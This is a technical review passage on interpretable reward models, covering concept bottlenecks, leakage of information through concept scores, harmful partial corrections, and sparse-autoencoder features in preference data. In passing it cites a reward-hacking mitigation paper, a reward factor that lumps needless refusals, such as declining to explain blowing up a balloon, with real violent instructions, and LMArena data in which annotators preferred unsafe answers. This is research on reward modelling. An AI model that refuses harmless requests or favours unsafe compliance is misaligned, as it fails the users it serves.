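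### Finding the list of concepts

Laguna and colleagues picked their ten concepts themselves, and ArmoRM's 19 were the ones that had labels. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring What Matters* that very few real data sets have concept labels. Much recent work therefore tries to obtain both the list of concepts and their labels automatically.

Label-free bottlenecks get their list of concepts from a language model. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this for safety judgements in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. GPT-4o read a large set of conversations and listed every word or phrase relevant to safety. The researchers removed near-duplicates, grouped the rest, and had GPT-4o name each group, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts. A text-embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, then marked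 a concept as present when its vector was close enough to the conversation's. A typical conversation had about ten concepts. The concepts describe what a text mentions, not whether the mention is harmful, so differences between annotators show up in the weights.

Post-hoc bottlenecks start from a trained network and look for concepts in its internal representations. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) names a network's internal features and merges nearly identical names. A model then labels a subset of the images, 25 at a time, and the researchers train a sequential bottleneck on those labels. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) asked volunteers whether such concepts were visible in an image, described it faithfully and explained the prediction. The volunteers saw only images that the model had classified correctly, so their answers cannot show whether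 the concepts help people notice the model's mistakes.

Automatically generated concept lists tend to be long. *AnyBottle* (2026) builds a short one by comparing the concept bottleneck with an unrestricted network trained on the same representations. Each round adds the concept that best explains the bottleneck's errors on inputs where the two disagree. Across six image and two text data sets, AnyBottle needed fewer concepts than other methods that don't use concept labels, and its accuracy stayed close to the unrestricted network's. ALGAE used a similar loop to add features to a robot's reward.

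A bottleneck can also be built without predefined concepts. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) includes a baseline that computes its reward from 32 linear units trained only on preferences. The output layer is also linear, so by the invertible-matrix argument no single unit has a fixed meaning.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) restricts its factors to be non-negative and names them afterwards. The results are not always concepts that a person would have chosen. One factor responds both to needless refusals, such as declining to explain how to blow up a balloon, and to answers that give real instructions for violence. Its label, "Safety Misfire / Low-Quality Reply", covers two faults that call for opposite corrections. (Reward models based on sparse autoencoders, such as the one by Zhang, Shi and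 colleagues (2026) in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, also name their features after training.)

None of these methods guarantees a complete list of concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) notes that label-free bottlenecks still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which implies that their concepts omit something useful. Some designs, such as the one in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta et al., 2025), let the missing information bypass the concepts through a side channel.

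### Concepts for agents that act

An agent can use a concept bottleneck to predict concepts from what it sees, then choose an action based on those concepts. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, stack several bottleneck layers so that experts can find and correct an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Labeling the concepts is harder here than in image recognition because the agent passes through millions of states during training.

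*LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of labels in three ways. It leaves most of the states the agent passes through unlabelled, since neighbouring states look almost the same. It trains several concept predictors and requests labels where they disagree most. It also alternates between learning concepts and learning to act, because a better agent reaches states that a less trained one never does. In Pong, for example, labels collected while the agent is still losing every rally provide little information about long rallies. Concept labels for a chatbot would go out of date in the same way, as fixed rubrics do.

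In tests on five simple games, the agent achieved nearly the maximum reward in each with 300 to 5,000 labels. An earlier method that labelled every state used 1 million to 15 million labels. In these tests, the labels standing in for human annotation came from the games' own code or memory, so they were nearly perfect. When GPT-4o supplied the labels, the agent reached 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in two grid games but less than 25% in the other three, where the concepts were quantities such as exact positions and speeds.

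*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a test for a list of concepts. Two states with identical concept values look the same to the agent, so each action should have nearly the same value in both under the best available behaviour. A list with only height and tilt fails this test for the coffee-carrying arm because it does not distinguish the laptop from the bare desk. However, the test requires knowing the reward, which a reward learner does not know.

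### Concepts from human annotators

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let annotators supply the concepts. The annotators watched two attempts by a robot, named the ways the attempts differed, and said which attempt was better in each way. One network learned to score an attempt for any phrase, with the Bradley-Terry loss applied separately to each phrase. Because the network takes the phrase as language input, it can treat "speed" and "fast" as related.

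In a task where the robot moved toast to a plate, annotators made 1,477 such judgements on 295 pairs and used 41 different names. In some attempts the robot picked up the toast with its gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, and in others it used the spatula but dropped the toast. An overall preference between one kind of attempt and the other is hard to give and hard to learn from. The list also changed as the robot improved. When the task was folding shorts, annotators first judged whether the robot made each fold, and later judged wrinkles and alignment.

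On four real tasks, with 20 attempts per method, the approach beat the next best by an average of 38 percentage points. Each pair yields several labels, so part of the gain could come from more data. In simulation, Torne and colleagues gave the overall-preference method as many comparisons as their own. The two methods then had similar success at arranging objects (84% against 79%, within the margin of error), but theirs was much better at placing a nut on the correct peg quickly.

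The robot learns to act for given target scores on each named axis. A user then picks the targets, and so chooses the trade-off between speed and care, which means the method learns no weights. This suits a person who knows what they want from one robot, but a chatbot reward needs such trade-offs set in advance.

For text, Oesterling and colleagues fitted a separate small model to each of 123 people's safety ratings of the same 350 chatbot conversations. A language model labelled the concepts in each conversation. Each rater's model consists of rules that combine these concepts, and it labels a conversation unsafe if any rule applies. For some raters, the rules depended on harmful statements by the user even when the chatbot had answered safely. These raters had apparently misread the task, which was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead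 of refusing, a case that the safety policy did not settle.

To test whether the concepts had driven the judgements, the researchers also edited the relevant content out of texts and asked the annotators, five language models, to judge them again. On most of the edited texts, the new judgements matched the small models' predictions, though some edits did little more than add a disclaimer. The researchers did not repeat the test with people, for whom the rules are less certain. When they compared demographic groups, they found that some rules in only one group's model were alternative descriptions of conversations that both groups had judged alike.

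## When concepts carry more than their names say

Concept bottlenecks are appealing because a person can trace each prediction to a few named scores. This works only if each score contains the information its name describes and nothing more. A score that also carries other information is said to leak, and it can leak badly even when it matches all its labels.

Suppose a reward model compares two answers on readability, and readability has no bearing on which answer raters prefer. The model could learn these scores for the difference between the answers:

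| First answer more readable? | First answer preferred? | "Readable" score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | −1 |
| No | No | −2 |

The score is positive exactly when the first answer is more readable, so a check against the concept labels finds no mistakes. But the score's size also encodes the winner, which the network can predict from the rest of the text. If the final layer is a small neural network, it can learn that 2 and −1 both mean the first answer wins, and its predictions will then not depend on readability.

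A linear final layer can't do this with one score, but it can with two overlapping ones. Let u be 1 if the first answer is more readable and −1 if it is less readable, and let v be 1 or −1 depending on whether raters preferred it. If the concepts "readable" and "clear" have identical labels, the model can score them as u + 0.5v and u − 0.5v. Weights of 1 and −1 then cancel u and leave v. (ArmoRM has overlapping concepts, but its weights cannot be negative, which rules out this particular combination.)

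### Measuring leakage

Mutual information, written I(A;B), is the average number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use it to define two forms of leakage. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's score for it, and Y the output label. Task leakage means that the score tells more about the output than the true concept does:

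I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y).

Leakage between concepts means that two scores tell more about each other than the true concepts do:

I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ).

If all four rows of the table are equally common, the readability label gives 0 bits of information about the preference and the score gives 1 bit. Parisini and colleagues divide this excess by the entropy of Y to get a measure between 0 and 1. The entropy is also 1 bit here, so the "readable" score has a task leakage of 1, the maximum.

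Other definitions use the whole set of scores. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information that the scores add about the output once the true concepts are known. Kalampalikis and colleagues use the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts.

A model can have low measured leakage without using its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues measured both forms of leakage in four designs, and one design scored almost zero because it predicted the label from the image and bypassed the concept scores. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied a different test to the same design. They measured how much a model's internal representation reveals about properties outside the concept list. On one set of images, it revealed about as much as an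 ordinary network's did.

### Why soft scores and joint training leak

A yes-or-no label holds at most one bit, while a decimal score can hold much more. The concept loss pushes the score towards the correct end of its range but does not penalise extra information in its exact value. In joint training, the loss on the final output also shapes the scores, so storing extra information that helps predict the output lowers the total loss.

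Parisini and colleagues illustrate this with two yes-or-no concepts and an output that is "yes" if either concept is. One model learned the concepts separately and rounded its scores to 0 or 1, which prevents leakage by construction. In a jointly trained model without rounding, the scores for the first concept also varied with the second concept and the output. When the researchers cut the weight on the concept loss to a hundredth, the scores followed the output more closely than the concept they were named after.

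Sequential training fixes the concept scores before the final layer learns, so the scores aren't optimized to carry extra information to that layer, but they can still do so. If long answers tend to get a readability score of 0.7 and short ones 0.9, the final layer can use the difference to detect length. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that researchers demonstrated this leakage first in joint training and soon after in sequential training. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) attributed the problem to soft scores.

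Some leaked information is not useful for the task. In one of Almudévar and colleagues' tests, the task was to name an object's shape, and its orientation was irrelevant. The concept model's representation still removed 21% of the uncertainty about orientation, compared with 43% for an ordinary network. The usual training objective does not require the network to discard this information.

Two other causes of leakage matter for reward models. Parisini and colleagues found that when the labels were yes or no, unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities, and a stronger concept loss did less to prevent it. They also found that linear final layers led to more leakage in seven of nine comparisons when the output was not a linear function of the concepts, because the scores had to carry the part of the relationship that the final layer could not represent. A simple final layer is easier to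 read, but it can therefore make the concept scores less trustworthy.

### What corrections reveal

A person who replaces a leaky score with the concept's true value also erases any other information in the score. In the first example, replacing the "readable" score with the plain label leaves the final layer with no information about the winner. A drop in accuracy after corrections is therefore a sign of leakage.

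Parisini and colleagues compared two models of simple synthetic images that both predicted every concept and every output correctly, so they had identical scores on ordinary accuracy measures. When the researchers set all the concepts to their true values, one model remained as accurate as the concepts allowed, while the other fell 67 percentage points below that level.

However, a model that responds well to corrections may still leak. Concept embedding models, for example, give each concept two vectors, one for "yes" and one for "no", and pass a mixture of them to the final layer. A correction selects the vector for the true value. These models often become more accurate when corrected, yet on the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, they were about as accurate after researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts. Their accuracy evidently depended on information in the vectors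 beyond the concepts' values.

Their response to corrections can also be misleading. Training usually includes random corrections, so the network can lower its loss by putting more information about the output into whichever vector it predicts is correct. A correction then improves the prediction partly because it selects the vector that holds more of this information. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage, and found it on the bird photographs and one synthetic data set but not on three others.

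### The dilemma of an incomplete list

A concept set is complete if, once the concepts are known, the input adds nothing about the output:

I(Y;X|C) ≈ 0.

For a reward model, X is the prompt with its answers and Y is the rater's choice. A complete set of concepts does not have to predict every choice, because even the full text cannot predict a rater's random slips. But if raters care about honesty and the set covers only readability and warmth, the set is incomplete because honesty is a missing feature. The model can then either predict less accurately without that information or encode it under another concept's name.

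When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from five data sets, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. Increasing the weight on the concept loss generally did not prevent it.

Almudévar and colleagues tried to enforce a strict bottleneck. For a yes-or-no concept, their method sets a target of 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", and penalises the squared distance between the score and its target. All answers with the same label should then get nearly the same score, leaving no room for other information. At the strictest setting, measured leakage fell to zero on two sets of synthetic images, but the models also lost much of their accuracy. On one of these sets, where the researchers had deliberately withheld information the task needed, accuracy dropped from 99.9% to 24.9%. Accuracy fell less on real photographs, from 77.6% to 73.5% on the birds.

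### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a strict bottleneck is the wrong goal because real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so an accurate model has to use information from outside the list. The useful question is then whether people can still correct the model. The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose each concept's representation splits into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a remainder Rᵢ, and let R be all the remainders together. The subscript −i means every concept except i.

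The first condition, sufficiency, is I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). It means that the remainders hold all the information about the output that the named concepts miss. The second, localisation, is I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ). It means that concept i's contribution to the prediction is in the part that a correction changes, so the model has no second copy elsewhere.

To encourage such leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term called L_int to the training loss. It is the loss on the output after every concept has been set to its true value:

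L_int = average of L_output(f(g(x with concepts set to c)), y).

Minimising this term provably achieves sufficiency if corrections change only the concept parts and the final layer is flexible enough. There is no such proof for localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects it to follow because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected values directly is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

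The main experiment used the bird photographs with 22 of the usual 112 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck, which barely leaks, identified 47.6% of the species. A hybrid model with 500 unnamed units reached 73.3% when trained with L_int. It predicted the concepts almost as well as the bottleneck did, and improved further with corrections. Without L_int, corrections had almost no effect on a hybrid of this size.

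Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and the strict model had 4.3 of the five in common, about as many as two strict models trained from different random starting points. Without L_int, the overlap was 2.0. The overlap of 4.3 suggests that the hybrid uses the named concepts in much the same way as the strict model does. But 500 small weights can together matter more than five large ones, and the hybrid's extra 26 points of accuracy must come from outside the named concepts.

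### What the critics object to

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The named concepts describe the tumour, but treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which they do not cover. If the model encodes an estimate of spread in its score for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade also erases that estimate. The doctor cannot check the reasons for the recommendation or predict how a correction will change it.

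Espinosa Zarlenga replies that critics rarely define interpretability precisely enough to test such claims, and that even a strict model only partly explains its predictions when its concept list is incomplete. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because a strict model's concept scores fully determine its answer, though it may be wrong about the bird, while a leaky model's scores do not. Someone who wants to identify the species will prefer the more accurate leaky model, but someone who wants to know what a reward model will reward has more reason to accept the strict model's loss of accuracy.

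Another objection concerns unfamiliar inputs, which Espinosa Zarlenga and others studied in an earlier paper, *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025). The leaked information comes from the input, so it can become unreliable when the input no longer resembles the training data, and correcting the named concepts does not repair it. In the 2026 defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concerns about spurious shortcuts are legitimate, but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general and does not try to refute them.

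### Corrections that make predictions worse

L_int trains a model for the case where someone has corrected every concept, but in practice a person will check two or three. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), by Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, studies what happens when only some concepts are corrected.

Correcting a concept's score can make the total reward wrong, even when the correction itself is accurate. Suppose a reward model gives honesty a weight of 1 and overrates the honesty of blunt answers by 0.7. Its unnamed units have learned to subtract 0.7 from the reward for blunt answers, so the total is right. If a person corrects the honesty score, the units still subtract 0.7, and the reward is 0.7 too low. Errors in two named concepts can cancel in the same way, and then correcting one makes the reward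 wrong until someone corrects the other.

Verghese and colleagues proved that the two conditions for benign leakage do not prevent the correction of a concept from increasing the expected error. In the cases they constructed, localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, yet the increase in error is arbitrarily large. The conditions describe where the information is, but they do not limit how the final layer responds to combinations of scores that did not occur in training.

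The experiments on bird photographs used 80 lists of 50 concepts. For each list, the researchers trained hybrid models and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. They called an order harmful if the average loss rose above its starting value at any point.

| Training | Change in loss after all corrections | Largest rise along the way | Harmful orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| With L_int | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
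| With L_int and L_mono | Not compared here | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

Without either term, correcting all 50 concepts increased the loss by 0.0198. With the first term, L_int, correcting all 50 no longer increased the loss, but in nine out of ten correction orders the loss still rose above its uncorrected level along the way. The second term, L_mono, penalises any increase in the loss when one more concept is added to a random set of corrected concepts. It adjusts only the unnamed units and the final layer, so training can't reduce the penalty by changing the concept scores. Accuracy stayed at about 78% in all three versions.

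The high percentages include any rise, however slight, and the typical rise was small. But these figures are averages over all the test images, so errors on individual birds could be much larger. Harm was greater when lists left out more of the relevant information, which is a concern for reward models because their lists are unlikely to be complete.

### A separate channel for what is left over

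In the example of the blunt answer, the correction did harm because the unnamed units stayed fixed. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, also from October 2026, let them change. Their model gives the leftover information its own set of units and predicts a joint normal distribution over these and the concept scores. When a person corrects the concepts from their predicted values μ_c to z_c, the expected values of the leftover units move from μ_r to

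μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c),

where Σ_cc contains the variances and covariances of the concept scores, and Σ_rc the covariances between leftover units and concepts. With one concept and one leftover unit, the shift is the correction times the covariance divided by the concept's variance. If honesty has a variance of 0.5 and a covariance of −0.5 with the leftover unit, lowering honesty by 0.7 raises the leftover unit by 0.7. That cancels the outdated subtraction, and the reward is right again.

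Marcou and colleagues tested the model on the birds with 22 concepts and on photographs of 50 kinds of animal with only 9 of their 85 concepts.

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck with yes-or-no scores | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Concept embedding model | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Leftover channel, without L_int | 64.4% | 91.9% |
| Leftover channel, with L_int | 68.2% | 91.8% |
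| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |

A linear classifier given the 9 true animal concepts reached only 76.2% accuracy, so the more accurate models must have used information beyond those concepts. With every bird concept corrected, the model with L_int exceeded 90%, while a linear classifier given the true bird concepts reached 84.9%.

These gains depend on how the model is trained. With 500 leftover units instead of 20 and no L_int, correcting the bird concepts barely changed the accuracy, because the final layer had learned to rely on the leftover channel. With L_int, the larger channel did not have this effect. The update also works only if the model learns a covariance between concepts and leftover units for each input, which the training does not guarantee. The accuracy curves average over random corrections, so they do not rule out the orders of correction that Verghese and colleagues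 found to be harmful.

### Leakage in reward models

Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of bottleneck leakage in a reward model. The closest evidence comes from a news classifier that Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues trained jointly on concepts and news categories, using each article's abstract and picture (*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2026). It reached 98.1% accuracy, against 98.5% without a bottleneck, but its concept scores leaked. Concepts that the model predicted poorly had more task leakage, and concepts with more task leakage also shared more information with each other. More accurate concept labels might therefore reduce leakage, although this is only a correlation within one kind of model.

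The Concept Bottleneck Reward Model has several of the features that encourage leakage. Laguna and colleagues trained the concepts and the preferences jointly, with equal weight, and used unbounded scores for labels that record only which answer is better. But they computed the preferences from the ten concepts alone, so there was no missing information for the concept scores to carry. Real raters' choices would not offer that protection, and accuracy in predicting those choices would not reveal leakage, since leakage can raise accuracy.

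Laguna and colleagues do report a different problem, also called leakage. Llama 3 had probably seen the UltraFeedback data, which was released before the model's training ended. Its text representations were already strongly correlated with the concept labels, which would explain why extra labels hardly helped. This contamination of the test data doesn't mean that the honesty score contains information about something other than honesty, but it can make a method for learning concepts look more efficient than it is. Laguna and colleagues warn that it would compound any leakage in the bottleneck itself.

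ArmoRM may have a related problem. Its ratings layer was trained without preference labels, but the layer's inputs came from a reward model that had already been trained to predict preferences. Some information about preferences could therefore have ended up in ratings with unrelated names.

Existing methods could measure this. UltraFeedback has concept labels for every pair in Laguna and colleagues' experiment, so researchers could compare how much information each score and each label contains about the preference. They could also replace the scores, a few at a time, with values based on the labels and check whether the predictions get worse. The test would be harder and more useful with preferences from real raters than with preferences computed from the concepts.

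A reward model could include a separate leftover score for whatever the listed concepts miss. Kalampalikis and colleagues limit how much their model relies on such a score and measure how much of the prediction still depends on the concepts. In the business-plan example, honesty and warmth together favoured the first answer by 0.6. If the leftover score favoured the second answer by 0.9, the second would win by 0.3, and an auditor could see that no named concept explained the result.

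## Finding interpretable features in preference data

A leftover score shows that a reward model's named concepts leave something out, but doesn't identify it. To find what is missing, researchers can reverse the usual order and extract features from the data before naming them. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a dense vector with a few features from a learned list.

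### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model turns a text into a vector of thousands of numbers, and a single number in it seldom has an obvious meaning. An autoencoder learns to convert such a vector x into a code z, and then to rebuild x from z. The version that Zhang and colleagues use for reward models works as follows:

1. Subtract a learned offset b from x and multiply by an encoder matrix, which gives one score for each of M features.
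2. Keep the K highest scores and set the rest to zero. The result is the code z.
3. Multiply z by a decoder matrix and add b back, which gives the reconstruction x̂.
4. Adjust the matrices and the offset to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² over many texts.

In symbols,

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b.

Each column dᵢ of W_dec is the direction for one feature, so the reconstruction is b plus a weighted sum of the K active directions. Training uses no feature labels. Other versions replace the fixed K with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values in z, which also pushes most of them to zero.

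Sparsity matters because the same vector can be a sum of features in more than one way. Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, b is zero, and the list contains the directions (1, 0) for hedging, (0, 1) for emojis and (0.8, 0.6) for refusals. The vector (1.6, 1.2) equals 1.6 units of hedging plus 1.2 units of emojis, but it also equals 2 units of refusals. If the encoder scores each feature by its inner product with the vector, the scores are 1.6, 1.2 and 2. With K = 1, the autoencoder keeps only the refusals feature and still reconstructs the vector exactly.

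By the invertible-matrix argument, preference comparisons alone do not determine the axes of a feature space. Sparsity favours axes on which each text needs only a few features, but researchers still have to test whether those axes match concepts that people use.

### From pairs of answers to named features

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to study preference data directly. Its method, WIMHF, uses an embedding model to turn each of two answers to the same prompt into a vector of 1,536 numbers, then gives the difference between the vectors to the autoencoder. The features therefore describe how the answers differ. For the business plan, a feature might be active because the first answer praises the user and the second doesn't.

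The autoencoder has 32 features, of which about four are active for an average pair. A positive activation means the first answer has more of the feature, and a negative one means the second does. Autoencoders that allowed only positive activations tended to learn each feature twice, once for each answer.

Thirty-two features is very few compared with autoencoders for language models, which often have tens of thousands. But two answers to the same prompt differ in far fewer ways than texts in general do. Longer lists did not improve predictions of people's choices, and a larger share of their features were near-duplicates or hard to name. Choosing the length still involves judgement, because on one data set a list of 128 contained 72 distinct features, compared with 24 for the list of 32.

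WIMHF next names the features. GPT-5 describes what distinguishes the answers in five pairs where a feature is strongly active. It does this for five different samples of pairs, producing five candidate names. To test each name, a smaller model labels which answer fits the name better, or whether neither does, in 300 other pairs where the feature is active. The name's fidelity is the correlation between these labels and the feature's activations. WIMHF keeps the name with the highest fidelity, and discards the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant.

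Only then does the method use people's choices. For each named feature, it fits the logistic regression

P(first answer wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the feature's activation and ℓ is the difference in word count. Both are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. If α is zero and β is 0.4, then one standard deviation more of the feature raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 60% against an equally long alternative. The length term is there because people often prefer longer answers. Without it, features that mostly track length show up as preferences in their own right.

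### What a data set can measure

A preference data set consists of prompts, the answers shown for each prompt, and the annotators' picks between those answers. The choice of prompts and answers limits what the picks can reveal. If both answers to every prompt are equally frank, the data can't show how much people value frankness, no matter how many annotators take part.

Movva and colleagues use "measurable preferences" for features that vary between answers and "expressed preferences" for features that predict which answer people choose. Finding measurable preferences requires no labels, so developers can check which features vary in their data before paying anyone to compare answers.

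PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the source of the answers matters. Annotators for both data sets received the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mainly in tone, style and whether they discuss a subject such as abortion at all. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. A reward model trained on PRISM alone would therefore learn little about such differences in content.

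### What annotators express

Some preferences, such as those for direct answers and for headings and lists, were common to most of the data sets. Most were specific to one data set, and some conflicted between data sets. In HH-RLHF, an early collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, an answer that went along with a violent or illegal request was 14 percentage points less likely to win. In LMArena, where the public votes on chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points. Flippant jokes raised an answer's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF.

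Each data set had its own autoencoder, so Movva and colleagues compared the data sets by having a language model judge the same named features in 10,000 pairs from each. Developers often combine such data sets to train one reward model, which would average the conflicting preferences, much as it averages the preferences of users who want formal answers and users who want casual ones.

In the LMArena data, the refusal feature was most active in pairs where one answer correctly declined a toxic request and the other complied. Annotators overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. The researchers reversed the choice in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was most active and retrained a small reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and its other scores did not fall noticeably.

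The first figure means the original data had taught the model to prefer unsafe answers. The relabelling fixed part of this but did not bring the reward model closer to what these annotators wanted. The researchers decided to override the annotators' preference, and the feature helped them find the choices to reverse.

The same features can show where annotators disagree. In Community Alignment, the most divisive feature was whether an answer used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues gave each annotator a personal weight on this feature alone, which improved predictions slightly. Developers could use this approach to personalise formatting while leaving political content the same for everyone.

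### How well the features predict choices

The researchers measured predictions by AUC, the probability that a model gives the first answer a higher chance of winning in a random pair where that answer won than in a random pair where it lost. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Their benchmark was an ordinary reward model they fine-tuned from a 3-billion-parameter language model.

| Data set | Sparse features | Ordinary reward model | Share of the gain over chance |
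|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

(The 67% is the average of the five shares. The ratio of the two average gains is slightly lower, at 65%.)

Four active features therefore capture much of the preference signal on LMArena but not on HH-RLHF. A regression on all 1,536 numbers of the embedding difference reached only 0.647 on HH-RLHF, so much of the gap there arises before the autoencoder. The embeddings covered the answers without the prompt, and adding terms for the interaction between prompt and answer raised the result to 0.674. Movva and colleagues had removed questions with objectively correct answers, since embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right, so the results describe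 subjective preferences and may not extend to mathematics or code.

Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices, and WIMHF never used these explanations. A language model compared 5,000 of them with the features active in each pair. It found that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, while 33.3% matched at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features. The features clearly carry information about people's stated reasons, but the matching was generous, since a third of the explanations matched inactive features.

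Movva and colleagues also compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI, which has a language model propose principles directly from individual comparisons. They took each method's top ten features on each of five data sets. After controlling for length and for the method's other features, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features significantly predicted people's choices, against 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's 50 principles. With both sets in one regression, the counts were 34 and 21. Inverse Constitutional AI did better only on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set, where 8 of its principles and 4 of WIMHF's features were significant in the joint regression.

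The principles tended to be broad, such as answering with creativity and clarity. They missed the LMArena preferences for unsafe answers and for Markdown formatting. WIMHF found more specific patterns. Both methods contributed significant features to the joint regression, so they can complement each other.

This comparison and the AUC results share a weakness. WIMHF's features apparently kept their original numerical activations, which can contain information that the names leave out, while a language model had to apply the written principles to each pair. The results therefore show how well the features predict choices, not how well a person could predict choices from the names. The comparison across data sets is better evidence for the names, because there a language model worked from the names alone.

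### Reward models that score through sparse features

WIMHF describes a data set. A reward model can also use sparse features to compute its scores, as in SARM, the model that Zhang and colleagues built. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3, using general web text, and then removed all the later layers. The reward is

r = Σ wᵢzᵢ,

which is the usual linear reward with the sparse code as its features. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the list has 65,536 features and 192 are active for each answer. The researchers froze the encoder and trained the weights, along with the layers beneath the encoder, on roughly 80,000 comparisons. GPT-4o then named the features from texts that activated them.

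On RewardBench 2, the largest SARM scored 73.6, and two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2. An ordinary reward model from the developers of the same preference data scored 71.8, although it was slightly better than the largest SARM on factuality and safety. ArmoRM, with its 19 named ratings, scored 66.5. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder's encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the largest SARM's score fell to 68.4, so the features from the web text helped.

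They also tested whether people could edit the reward by multiplying the weight of the feature most strongly associated with safe answers by a constant. Rewards for the preferred answers to safety questions rose, while the distribution of other rewards hardly changed. This result is partly guaranteed, because changing a weight can affect only answers in which that feature is active. The test shows that the feature is active mostly in safe answers, but it might respond to something that accompanies safety, such as a polite refusal.

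The autoencoder learned its features from the original Llama activations, but reward training changes those activations by updating the layers beneath the frozen encoder. Information about the preferred answer can then leak into a feature's activation, as in a jointly trained concept bottleneck. GPT-4o named the features after this training, so the names describe the final model, but nothing in the reward training restricts each feature to a single meaning.

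In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) avoided this by leaving the whole language model unchanged. They took an existing autoencoder and counted how often each feature was active in preferred and in rejected answers. They selected the 128 features whose activity was most skewed towards preferred answers and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. For a new answer, they computed the inner product of its representation with each selected feature's direction, and a small neural network turned these 256 numbers into a reward. Training used about 1,000 comparisons per task and less than 1% as many adjustable parameters as ordinary reward models.

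The table shows accuracy for the reward models built on Gemma 2 9B, with different inputs to the final network.

| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse activations of the features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Selected feature directions (SparseRM) | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Whole representation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

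Random directions came within three percentage points of the selected directions' accuracy, so most of SparseRM's accuracy does not depend on having found meaningful features. Its inputs are also not sparse, because an inner product with a direction such as "refusal" is almost never exactly zero, even when refusal is inactive in the autoencoder's code. In the earlier example, the vector (1.6, 1.2) has inner products of 1.6 with hedging and 1.2 with emojis, although only refusal is active in its code. The feature names therefore explain less of a SparseRM score than of a SARM score.

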